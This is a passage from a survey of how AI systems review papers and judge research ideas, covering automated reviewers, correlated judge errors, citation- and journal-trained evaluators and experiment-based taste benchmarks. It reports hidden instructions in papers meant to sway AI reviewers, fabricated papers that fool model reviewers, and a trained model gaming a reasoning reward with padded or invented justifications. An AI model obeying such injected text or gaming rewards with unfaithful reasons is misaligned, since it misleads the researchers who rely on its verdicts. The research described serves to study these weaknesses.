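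The FARS papers came with reports from PaperReview.ai, an automated reviewing service, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), a study of how people can oversee AI-generated research. The study began while FARS was still running and covers only the first 103 papers. The service's web page, *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, reports a test on ICLR 2025 papers. The service's scores had a correlation of 0.42 with those of one human reviewer, and two human reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.41 with each other, so matching a single human reviewer is a low standard. The service scored accepted papers above rejected ones in 75% of pairs, compared with 84% for a human reviewer, although human scores have an advantage here because they help determine which papers are accepted.

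Tang and colleagues recruited volunteers rather than rely on automated reviews, because current systems are not designed to detect invented citations or results that do not match the code. They gave the volunteers each paper's code and logs and asked them to check its claims. They selected 88 of 583 applicants, and 55 of those delivered 282 usable reviews in 23 days, or about 12 a day. FARS had written between nine and ten papers a day, so three reviews of each would have required about 29 reviews a day. As a result, 26 papers had no review and 45 had only one.

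The average rating was 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 was the acceptance threshold, and nobody gave more than 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had a single reviewer. Only two of the 95 papers with two or three reviewers averaged that high. This is the winner's curse again, since one generous reviewer can put a paper at the top when nobody else has read it. Reviewers also reported integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers they read.

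The volunteers themselves reported using a language model in 74.5% of the reviews, mainly to polish the wording or summarise the paper. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that a detection company flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. Some authors have tried to exploit AI-generated reviewing by hiding instructions in their papers that tell a model to give a favourable review.

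### Persuasive papers without experiments

A paper can mislead a model without any hidden instructions. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that nobody had run. For each paper, it invented and plotted the data and used either one of five tactics or all five together. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, scored the papers. Jiang and colleagues chose the threshold score for acceptance that brought the panel's acceptance rate for a sample of real ICLR 2025 submissions closest to the conference's own rate, about 32%.

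The most effective tactic was to claim extraordinary improvements over earlier methods. The panel accepted 67% of papers that did this, about twice the rate for real submissions, and 82% with a slightly lower acceptance threshold. Even with the weakest tactic, reporting only flattering comparisons, it accepted 32%. Papers that combined all five tactics made reviewers more suspicious, and the panel accepted 52% of them, less than with exaggerated improvements alone.

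Integrity concerns often had no effect on the score. o3, the reviewer that raised them most often, did so for about 38% of the papers with extraordinary gains, but still gave a third of those papers an accepting score. Jiang and colleagues then told the reviewers to check explicitly for fabrication, and tested them on 50 real and 50 invented papers. The share of papers on which at least one reviewer raised a concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. o3 correctly distinguished real papers from invented ones 67% of the time, but flagged 45% of the real ones. The other two models did no better than guessing.

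One proposed remedy is to block a flagged paper unless a senior human reviewer overrules the flag. The reviewers in the experiment were 2025 models that could not run code or inspect data, and newer models with those abilities may do better. However, GPT-5 wrote its papers without knowing how the reviewers would respond, whereas an agent in a research loop sees its reviews and can keep revising until the score goes up.

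### A preference for model-written papers

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025; since updated with 2026 models) tested whether model reviewers favour papers that other models wrote. Li and colleagues took 100 human-written ICLR papers and had DeepSeek models write papers from the same keywords. To save money, the DeepSeek models predicted their experimental results instead of running the experiments. Li and colleagues capped the predicted gains at those of the matching human paper, so that larger claims could not explain a higher score.

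The main reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, gave the model-written papers significantly higher scores than the human-written ones, although the model-written papers reported invented results. Human annotators did not share this preference. GPT-5.5 had seemed competent beforehand, matching 80% of the decisions on a separate set of ICLR papers, half of them accepted. DeepSeek wrote the model-written papers, so the bias is not limited to a model's own text. Writing style probably accounts for some of the bias, because scores also tended to rise after a language model polished a human-written paper.

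Language model reviewers also kept giving low scores to human-written papers about limitations, such as the risks or unfairness of AI systems, even after several rounds of revision. Human annotators considered those papers valuable. A search guided by these scores would gradually stop proposing such work.

*Research Analysis*, a page on a personal website, gives a rough comparison of AI and human reviewers at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research by AI systems. It reports that the AI reviewers scored papers about one point higher than the human reviewers on a six-point scale. They gave the top score to one paper that a human gave a 2 because its benchmark was flawed. There were few human-written papers for comparison, so the higher scores could reflect generosity toward all papers as much as a preference for AI writing.

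### Finding faults and giving scores

Models do better at pointing out specific faults. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated individual criticisms from reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A reviewing agent running GPT-5.2 met the standard for correctness, significance and evidence in 60% of its criticisms, compared with about 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct but only 60% of the time on how much it mattered, for which they had three options.

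For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into papers from eight fields, including false claims, faulty reasoning and altered equations. The best system, an open-source tool called OpenAIReview running GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the errors. When the researchers made the tool available to the public, users complained most about false alarms and trivial objections.

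Nguyen and colleagues also tried scoring papers by the number of comments, assuming that weaker papers get more. This method picked the better of two papers 83% of the time, but the pairs were easy because each had one paper from a strong group and one from a weak group, chosen by citations, awards or review scores. Accuracy was 66% when award-winning or highlighted papers were compared with randomly chosen rejected ones. The papers dated from 2021 and 2022, so the models may also have learned in training which ones became famous.

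A system can use a language model's criticisms to improve a paper without trusting the model's scores. In the revision loop of *AppliedScientist* (2026), one reviewer both guides the changes and scores each version, so the paper may become tailored to that reviewer. A second reviewer therefore scores saved versions, and the agent that writes the paper never sees those reviews. This is a held-out test, but it is less independent if the two reviewers tend to make the same errors.

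### Why more judges help less than expected

If one model is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to average several. Suppose k judges each make errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is then

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first, which comes from errors the judges share. The table shows the variance for σ² = 4.

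| Judges | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 2.93 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 2.56 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 2.42 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.40 |

If the errors of k judges have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the judges are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is about 0.6, ten judges are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 1.7. In a search, the judges' shared error does the same damage as bias, and their agreement makes an overrated winner look safe.

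*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

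Majority voting was 72.0% accurate, and the best single model was 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered little of the accuracy lost to the correlation. In practice, though, finding the best model requires correct answers, and research proposals have few, so a panel gives some protection against choosing a bad judge.

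Adding judges from different developers helps more than adding copies of one model. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, but this panel did beat every individual member. Neither study measured judgements of research, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

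Jiang and colleagues proved that averaging more reviewers' scores rapidly makes errors rarer, assuming the reviewers err independently. But their panel of three still accepted most of the papers that reported invented, extraordinary gains, since the same exaggeration could raise all three scores.

Extra reviewers are more useful for finding errors than for voting on quality, because only one of them has to notice a mistake. When Nguyen and colleagues pooled the findings of six models, the share of inserted errors caught rose from 71.6% to 83.3%. Pooling also collects every model's false alarms, so someone still has to sort through them.

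### Choosing the next research step

Researchers also choose what to do next many times a day, long before there is a paper to review. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an attempt to measure how well models make these choices. The company looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that delayed the work. It then gave various Claude models the session up to that point and had them propose a next step.

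The judge was another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out. It preferred the proposal from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, to the human's choice 51% of the time. It preferred the proposal from Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

Anthropic chose these moments because the human had gone wrong, so the results do not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the company's researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like. In a second set of 127 moments, where the human's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. If research decisions were split equally between the two kinds of moment, a model with these results would win about 42% of comparisons, but the real proportions are unknown.

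The second set also shows that the judge did not automatically favour proposals from other Claude models. A smaller bias is still possible, and it could have grown between November and April if newer models write more convincing proposals. Researchers could test for it by judging a sample of the same moments without knowing which proposal came from a model. The judge also had information about where the human's choice had led, but nobody had carried out the model's proposal, so the judge could only predict its result.

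## Citations, journal decisions and past results as training signals for judgement

Expert labels like those in Anthropic's TASTE are slow to collect, but research communities have already made millions of judgements in their ordinary work. Researchers cite some papers and ignore others, journals accept some and reject others, and experiments show which of two methods scores higher. These records provide labels with almost no extra work.

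For each kind of record, a research group gives a model a description of a past project and asks it to predict the hidden outcome. The group can train the model on the outcomes of some projects and test it on others. But the records measure different things. Citations show how much later work used a paper, journal decisions show what editors and reviewers accepted, and benchmark results show what worked on the benchmark.

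Most of these studies give the model two projects and ask which did better. Many ask in both orders to guard against order bias, and count an answer as correct only if it is right both times. A model that guesses at random each time scores 25%, and one that always picks the first project scores zero. A model with real skill can still score only 50%, for example if it picks the same project in both orders on two thirds of the pairs and is right on three quarters of those. Training can therefore raise the score by making a model more consistent as well as by improving its judgement.

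### Predicting citations

*TastyBench* tests whether models can predict citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations. It uses 38 papers that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning, drawn from a set of 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations. The 38 were ranked by citations per month over their first 15 months. A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea, without the results, and other models compared the ideas in pairs to produce an Elo ranking. The score was the correlation between the Elo ranking and the citation ranking.

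Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. Telling them outright that only citation velocity mattered, instead of asking which project to pursue, made no difference. Longer summaries of the methods, for the 25 papers with suitable full text, did not help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 only when it read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often hint at the results.

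The creators concluded that these models did not have superhuman research taste, but they declined to call it subhuman. They had no human scores for comparison, and they suspected that citation velocity might partly measure the authors' prestige or access to computing power. All the papers had also appeared and attracted citations, so the test could not show whether a model recognises an idea that will fail. A random ranking of only 38 papers would typically give a correlation about 0.16 above or below zero, so small differences between models mean little.

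Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models on a far larger record. From 2.1 million papers they made 720,341 pairs, matched by field and date, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. The model read each paper's title and abstract, reasoned about them and picked one paper, and was rewarded for picking the more cited one. They call the result Scientific Judge.

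Training raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, too close to the trained model's score for a test of this size to separate them. A model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 5% to 62%. Its initial score was so far below 25% that it suggests the model's answers depended mostly on the order of each pair, so the model probably achieved much of the gain by becoming more consistent.

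These results look much better than TastyBench's, but the task was easier. The papers in each pair had clearly different citation counts, whereas TastyBench ranked papers on one narrow subject that had all done fairly well. Abstracts also usually include the results, which someone choosing a project doesn't have yet, so Scientific Judge learned to predict the reception of finished work.

Training also helped the 30-billion-parameter judge compare conference submissions with different review scores, raising its accuracy on these pairs from 76.8% to 88.5%. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved in mathematics and physics. Reviewers and citing authors seem to reward some of the same things, although review scores and citations could also share a bias.

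### An idea generator rewarded by the judge

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose follow-ups to highly cited papers. For each paper the generator wrote a group of G ideas, and the judge compared every idea with every other. The reward for idea i was its share of wins,

rᵢ = (number of ideas that i beat) / (G − 1).

Three other language models then voted on whether each trained generator's ideas had more potential impact than those of the same model before training. The larger generator won 81.5% of these comparisons. When Tong and colleagues instead trained it against a judge that had never trained on citations, it still won 73%. Most of the improvement over an even split therefore came from training against any model judge, and training the judge on citations added 8.5 percentage points. On papers published after the training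 period, it added 12.5 points.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody ran the experiments the generator proposed. The result shows that one model can learn to write ideas that other models prefer, but it is unknown whether those ideas would earn more citations or work at all.

### Fashion and fame

Several factors that affect citations have little to do with the quality of an idea. *From Newborn to Impact* (2025), a study of citation prediction, includes author reputation, venue prestige and the "hotness" of the topic among its predictors. It measures hotness by counting the previous year's papers on the same keywords. A popular topic has more researchers who might cite a new paper, so an agent rewarded for citations has a reason to choose topics that were popular the year before.

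*How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (2026) looked for features inside a language model that predict how often a paper will be cited. Some of these features identified surveys and literature reviews, which tend to collect more citations. Others responded to popular technologies, such as big data and cloud computing. Writing more surveys would raise a laboratory's citations without improving its research questions, which is an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law.

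Tong and colleagues checked whether the judge had learned only which authors and subjects are popular. They tested it on 541 pairs linked to the same faculty member and on 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so the judge had learned more than that. However, these controls don't remove other influences. In one of their examples, the judge correctly favoured a paper on an optimization algorithm after considering its "citation momentum", among other things, which describes the paper's audience more than its idea.

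Citations also arrive slowly. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected citations over all future years, but they have to train on the citations it has so far. If an idea's importance becomes clear only after ten years, it counts as a poor choice in the early data, and the judge learns to reject similar ideas.

### Journal decisions

A journal's decision comes sooner than a citation record and is made by people whose task was to assess the work. In *Merit or networks?*, Li (2026) studied economics using an evaluator trained on such decisions. It predicts which of four tiers of journal published a paper from a short "pitch" of the paper's question and contribution, without names or institutions. It is right about 70% of the time in economics, against 25% for guessing and about 30% for frontier models without this training.

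The evaluator comes from a companion study of eight social sciences. For each field, researchers trained language models on a few thousand pitches labelled exceptional, strong, fair or limited based on the journal. The accuracy of the best model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, the one field with a panel of human experts, the best trained model placed 59.2% of 120 articles in the right tier. The experts' majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 articles where they had a clear favourite tier. Eleven frontier models without this training averaged 31.1%.

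Choosing a tier for a pitch partly tests knowledge of where a field draws the boundaries between tiers. Six of the eleven frontier models never used the lowest tier, and the experts agreed moderately on the order of the pitches but placed the boundaries differently. A trained version of GPT-4.1 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 55% to 39% at choosing tiers, but by only 84% to 77% at picking the better of two pitches. Much of what the model learned in training was the grading scale, which a system that only ranks ideas does not need.

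Journal standards also change over time. A model trained on management journals' decisions from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on articles from 2025 onwards, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent decisions. Journals had become more selective, so the model trained on older decisions labelled far too many articles exceptional.

The trained models were more useful when their confidence was high. Across the eight fields, they were right about 95% of the time on the 10% of pitches where their confidence was highest. A laboratory could let such a model decide those cases and send the rest to people, though the model's decisions would still reflect the journals' standards.

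### What the journals reward

Li studied how far those standards measure quality by scoring 6,208 economics working papers from 2010 to 2015 and tracking where each one ended up. Li used a separate rubric to grade execution, meaning the rigour of the methods and the clarity of the writing. Li also measured the authors' connections to journal editors and other prominent economists, using only information from before each paper appeared.

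These measures, together with the authors' track records and a general-purpose model's rating, explained about a fifth of the variation in whether a paper reached a leading journal. Execution accounted for 37% of the explained variation, connections for 24% and the trained evaluator's idea score for 16%. For the five most prestigious journals, the share due to connections rose to 39%. Among papers whose ideas the evaluator rated only fair, 1.9% of those by unconnected authors reached one of these five journals, compared with 14.1% of those by highly connected authors.

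Some of that gap could reflect qualities of the papers that neither the evaluator nor the rubric detected, and Li does not claim that it measures favouritism alone. The pattern held when Li replaced the trained evaluator with the general-purpose model, which had not been trained on journal outcomes. If connections do help a paper get into a top journal, some labels in the training data are too high, and the labels are least reliable in the top tier, which matters most in a search for the best ideas.

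Hiding the authors' names does not fully solve this. Connected authors may favour certain topics and ways of framing a question, and a model trained on where their papers appeared can learn to reward those features. Li found that papers by connected authors had idea scores at least 0.3 points higher on the four-point scale. Those authors may have had better ideas, or the evaluator may have learned their style, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone.

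Journal decisions and citations also track different qualities. A one-standard-deviation improvement in execution was associated with a rise in log citations about five times as large as the same improvement in the idea score. Li concludes that the evaluator reflects top-journal acceptance more than citations. Even among the top 1% of papers by idea score, 17.5% never appeared in any journal on Li's list.

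### Predicting which method works better

Benchmark results depend less on opinion. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods compared in the same paper, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and counted as better the one that won on more of the benchmarks. They removed the results from the descriptions, trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, and tested it on 1,585 pairs with at least one method published after the model's knowledge cutoff. A search tool supplied related papers from before that date.

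The trained system was right 77% of the time. Without this training, GPT-4.1 scored about 51%, as did other leading models of the period. Wen and colleagues call this no better than guessing. But they counted an answer as wrong if it changed when the options were reordered, so the scores may understate some models' skill.

Twenty-five experts in language processing were recruited for comparison with the system, and five of them judged each of 45 published pairs, spending nine minutes on a pair on average. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time and the system 64.4%, a difference of seven pairs. Using only the best expert on each topic raised the human score to 60%, but that figure is inflated because those experts were chosen by their scores on the same pairs. The system probably does better than a hurried panel, but 45 pairs are too few to say by how much.

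The most demanding test used ideas that had never appeared online. Researchers in an earlier study had carried out 35 proposals, half from a language model and half from people, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the existing method it was meant to improve on, which left 33 pairs after excluding ties. The system picked the better one in 21 of them, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. If most of the new ideas failed, always choosing the existing method would also score well, so that rule is a better comparison than random guessing.

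If the figure holds, it is still useful. A laboratory that can run only one method from each pair would pick the better one 64 times in 100 instead of 50, and each correct choice would save a hundred hours of work on the worse one.

In published papers, the proposed method usually beats the ones it is compared with, so a model could score well by picking the newer method. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed when the older method had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing descriptions did not mislead the system either. The team also had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised methods. On average, accuracy was 81% where a shortcut pointed to the right answer and 69% where it did not. The system therefore used some of these features, or something correlated with them, but did not depend on them.

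### The same task with small models

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, showed that a small model can learn to predict which of two research ideas will do better on a given benchmark. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards in natural language processing. After training, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

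That 77.1% only partly measures forecasting, because Mule and colleagues split the ideas at random within each period, so the training data contained other ideas from the same leaderboards and years. The model could have learned which kinds of method were winning at the time. On 705 newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties, the same model scored 45.7%. The best trained version scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. GPT-5's score fell too, so the new pairs were harder for all the models, but the trained model lost most of its advantage.

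The best small model scored 67.5% on the pairs Wen and colleagues had collected, well above guessing but below the 77% scored by the larger system trained on such pairs.

Mule and colleagues also trained the model to explain its choices by rewarding it for giving reasons before a correct answer. One version stopped giving reasons but still earned the reward for the required format. When they penalised short answers, it repeated three or four sentences before its verdict. Another version justified its choices by calling one idea "more recent", although the descriptions had no dates. These models still predicted winners more than 70% of the time. A correct prediction is therefore poor evidence that the stated reasons produced it, and researchers who use those reasons to decide whether to trust a verdict could be misled.

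Picking the better of two methods also does not show whether either is worth running. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) therefore asks models to estimate the score an idea will reach, which would let a laboratory compare the expected gain with the cost.

### Failures that nobody published

All these records leave out most of the research that failed. Suppose researchers try 500 projects of type A, of which 10% work, and 100 of type B, of which 50% work. If only the successes are published, the literature contains 50 of each. A model trained on that literature cannot tell that type B projects are five times as likely to succeed. More data of the same kind does not help, because it still omits the number of projects attempted.

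*Dead Science Walking* (2026) says such a literature "under-teaches falsification". The pairs of methods in the benchmark studies include losers, but most of these were good enough to have been published earlier. Ideas that researchers abandoned after a week are missing, and they are probably the most common kind that an automated search has to reject.

Records of failure can be valuable. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a 2016 experiment in which chemists trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make new compounds. The model predicted the right conditions for making new vanadium selenites better than experienced chemists did. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* argues that leaving failures unpublished used to be reasonable, because finding someone else's failed experiment took more effort than repeating it. Language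 models can now search such records with little effort. Automated laboratories can readily supply them, because their logs already contain every attempt.

### Outcomes the model already knows

A model may also have memorized the outcome it is supposed to predict, especially if the paper is famous. The usual safeguard is to test on papers published after the model's training data ends. Tong and colleagues did this with 904 pairs from 2025, and their larger judge scored 83.1%, slightly higher than on the older pairs. But those papers had had little time to collect citations, so the test covers only early attention.

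*PreScience* (2026), a benchmark that includes predicting what a new paper will contribute, compared each model's scores on papers from the month before its cutoff with its scores on papers from the month after. GPT-5.2's average fell from 5.71 to 5.60, Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 5.05 to 5.01, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 4.90 to 5.06. Leakage therefore had little effect near the cutoff. It could have a larger effect on older papers, because people have had longer to discuss those online.

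### Comparing proposals with the next year's papers

The studies so far ask models to judge someone else's ideas. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked instead whether models propose what researchers go on to do. They had agents write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature of four areas of AI research as it stood at the end of 2025. They then compared the proposals with the papers that researchers in each area published between January and August 2026.

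One measure compares two documents' reference lists by dividing the number of references they share by the number of distinct references across both lists. If each cites 20 papers and they share 10, the similarity is 10/30, or a third. The other measure compares ideas. One language model divides each abstract into its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and another checks which parts match. Rarer matches count for more, so a shared research plan raises the score more than a shared problem.

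Human papers seldom match one another on these measures either. The 2026 papers scored only 11 to 14% on ideas when compared with the rest of their own community. Zhong and colleagues use such scores as the human level. The agents reached about 26% of the human level on references and 18% on ideas. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

The agents matched the human papers more closely on problems than on solutions. Some language models, for example, consist of many "experts", only a few of which fit in fast memory, and loading the others takes time. To reduce this delay, one human paper retrained the part of the model that selects experts so that it would reuse recent ones, while an agent predicted which experts a prompt would need and loaded them early. These count as different approaches, but that does not show that the agent's was worse.

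Leakage does not seem to have helped the models match human ideas. The two models trained before 2026 matched more of them than the four released in 2026, whose training data might have included some of the papers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose training data ends in March 2026, matched ideas at about the same rate relative to the human level for papers from before and after that date.

Eleven reviewers also rated 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which was which. On a 100-point scale, the papers averaged 49 overall and the proposals 39. The gap was widest on expected success, where the papers averaged 71 and the proposals 50. Proposals that matched no human paper scored lowest on this measure, at 47, compared with 54 for those that did. Zhong and colleagues infer that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

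That inference is only partly secure. In 86% of reviews of the proposals, the reviewer thought a language model had written the proposal, so the test was not really blind. The human researchers had also had the chance to drop ideas that failed, while nobody had tried the proposals. Across models, matching more human ideas did not go with higher ratings. Llama 4 Scout matched the most, so choosing a model by how well it matched the community would have picked it, but its proposals got the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched among the fewest and got the highest ratings, at 47, close to the human papers.

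### Agreeing with a field and being right

Citations, journal decisions and next year's papers all come from the field itself, so they are less likely than a benchmark result to contradict what the field believes. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that a model trained on published work starts from the consensus and is therefore biased against ideas that depart from it. Where the consensus is sound, this bias does little harm and filters out many bad ideas.

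When the consensus is wrong, an evaluator trained on it will misjudge some kinds of work more than others. An evaluator trained on the physics of the early 1880s would have favoured research that assumed the luminiferous aether. It might well have approved the Michelson–Morley experiment, which set out to measure the Earth's motion through the aether. But it would probably not have given a high score to a theory that did without the aether.

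## Testing research judgement by running the experiments

Testing an idea can show that everyone who rated it was wrong, as Michelson and Morley's experiment showed that believers in the aether were. Results are therefore a stronger test of research judgement than opinions, citations or journal decisions, but someone has to run the experiment to get them.

### Ratings before and after the work

In an earlier study, specialists in language processing rated research proposals without knowing who had written them, and gave higher scores to a language model's ideas than to those of human experts. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether that advantage remained once people carried out the proposed research.

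They recruited 43 researchers, who named their preferred topics and then received an idea at random. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each building the method, running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

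| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance. Reviewers gave both groups almost the same marks for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea, so careless work on the model's ideas probably doesn't explain the drop.

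If the later scores are a fair guide to quality, the original ratings were biased towards the model's ideas by about 1.3 points. Part of the bias may come from how the agent chose what to submit. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent started with 4,000 ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Such heavy selection favours ideas that look good on paper, and human raters may respond to the same features.

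The original ratings also poorly predicted which ideas within each group would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after the work was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. With about 20 ideas in each group, these figures are uncertain by about 0.2 either way, so a modest positive correlation is still possible.

The reviewers' comments suggest why the scores changed. People who rated a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One called an idea exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had improved anything, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that the first group had almost entirely overlooked. Six of the model's ideas originally included evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages,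 but the researchers replaced these with automatic grading to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

All the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models. The model that generated ideas for the study dates from 2024, so current models may show a smaller gap. The final scores were still opinions, though reviewers had results to base them on. Even a study this small took about 4,400 hours of research. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, the research and reviews come to roughly $120,000, or nearly $3,000 per idea.

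### A Researcher that cannot write code

A study does not need reviewers if its tasks have reliable numerical scores. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used eight such tasks to measure one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and learn from their results. They set the problems themselves, so the test does not cover choosing a problem.

In an ordinary test of research agents, a model with good ideas can fail because it writes poor code. TasteVal therefore divides the work between two agents. The model under test is the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and may not write or run experiment code. The Coder, which is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, implements each experiment on a single Nvidia H100 GPU and reports the results. The Coder may not suggest experiments or interpret results, and if a description leaves out something important, it sends the experiment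 back instead of filling it in. Two other models monitor the exchange in each direction.

Each attempt ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. The Researcher sees its validation score after each experiment, but never its test score, which decides the result. An automated auditor looked for reward hacking, and Jaffe and Sherburn checked each flagged case by hand. They confirmed no cases in the final submissions of the leading models.

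They keep the tasks secret so that solutions cannot leak into training data, but they published one unused task. In it, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small language model on the selection and measures how well it predicts good-quality text, with every language counting equally. The pool has 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would mean repeating all the Zulu text between four and five times. The Researcher has to decide whether that repetition helps, how to filter out spam and which of these questions to use processor time on.

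For comparison, 24 researchers with relevant experience attempted the tasks with the same budgets and the same Coder. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two researchers attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

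### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn define experimental taste by how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given result:

compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach score s / model's hours to reach score s,

where s is the lower of the two final scores. In their worked example, the expert reaches a final score after the full 40 hours. The model finishes higher, and had already passed the expert's final score after 20 hours. Its multiplier is 40/20 = 2, so it has twice the expert's experimental taste by this definition.

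If the model finishes with a lower score than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score. For example, if the model needed all 40 hours to reach that score and the expert passed it after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine runs and tasks using the geometric mean, so a task on which the model is four times as efficient as the expert cancels out one on which it is a quarter as efficient.

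Once a model beats the expert, the ratio depends only on how quickly it caught up, not on how far it went beyond the expert. The ratio also can't distinguish between very weak models. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of three references (GPT-4, the human experts and Claude Opus 5.0) is closest to it in age. They then convert the result into expert units using models that overlap with two references, so the figures for the newest models depend partly on this conversion.

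The evaluation covered 20 models, with six runs per task. The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the final score on a scale where a deliberately weak starting solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1.

| | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
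| Expert baseline | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |

The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the experts, even though the comparison favors the experts by setting typical model runs against the best human attempt on each task. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, while a human attempt cost $9,123.

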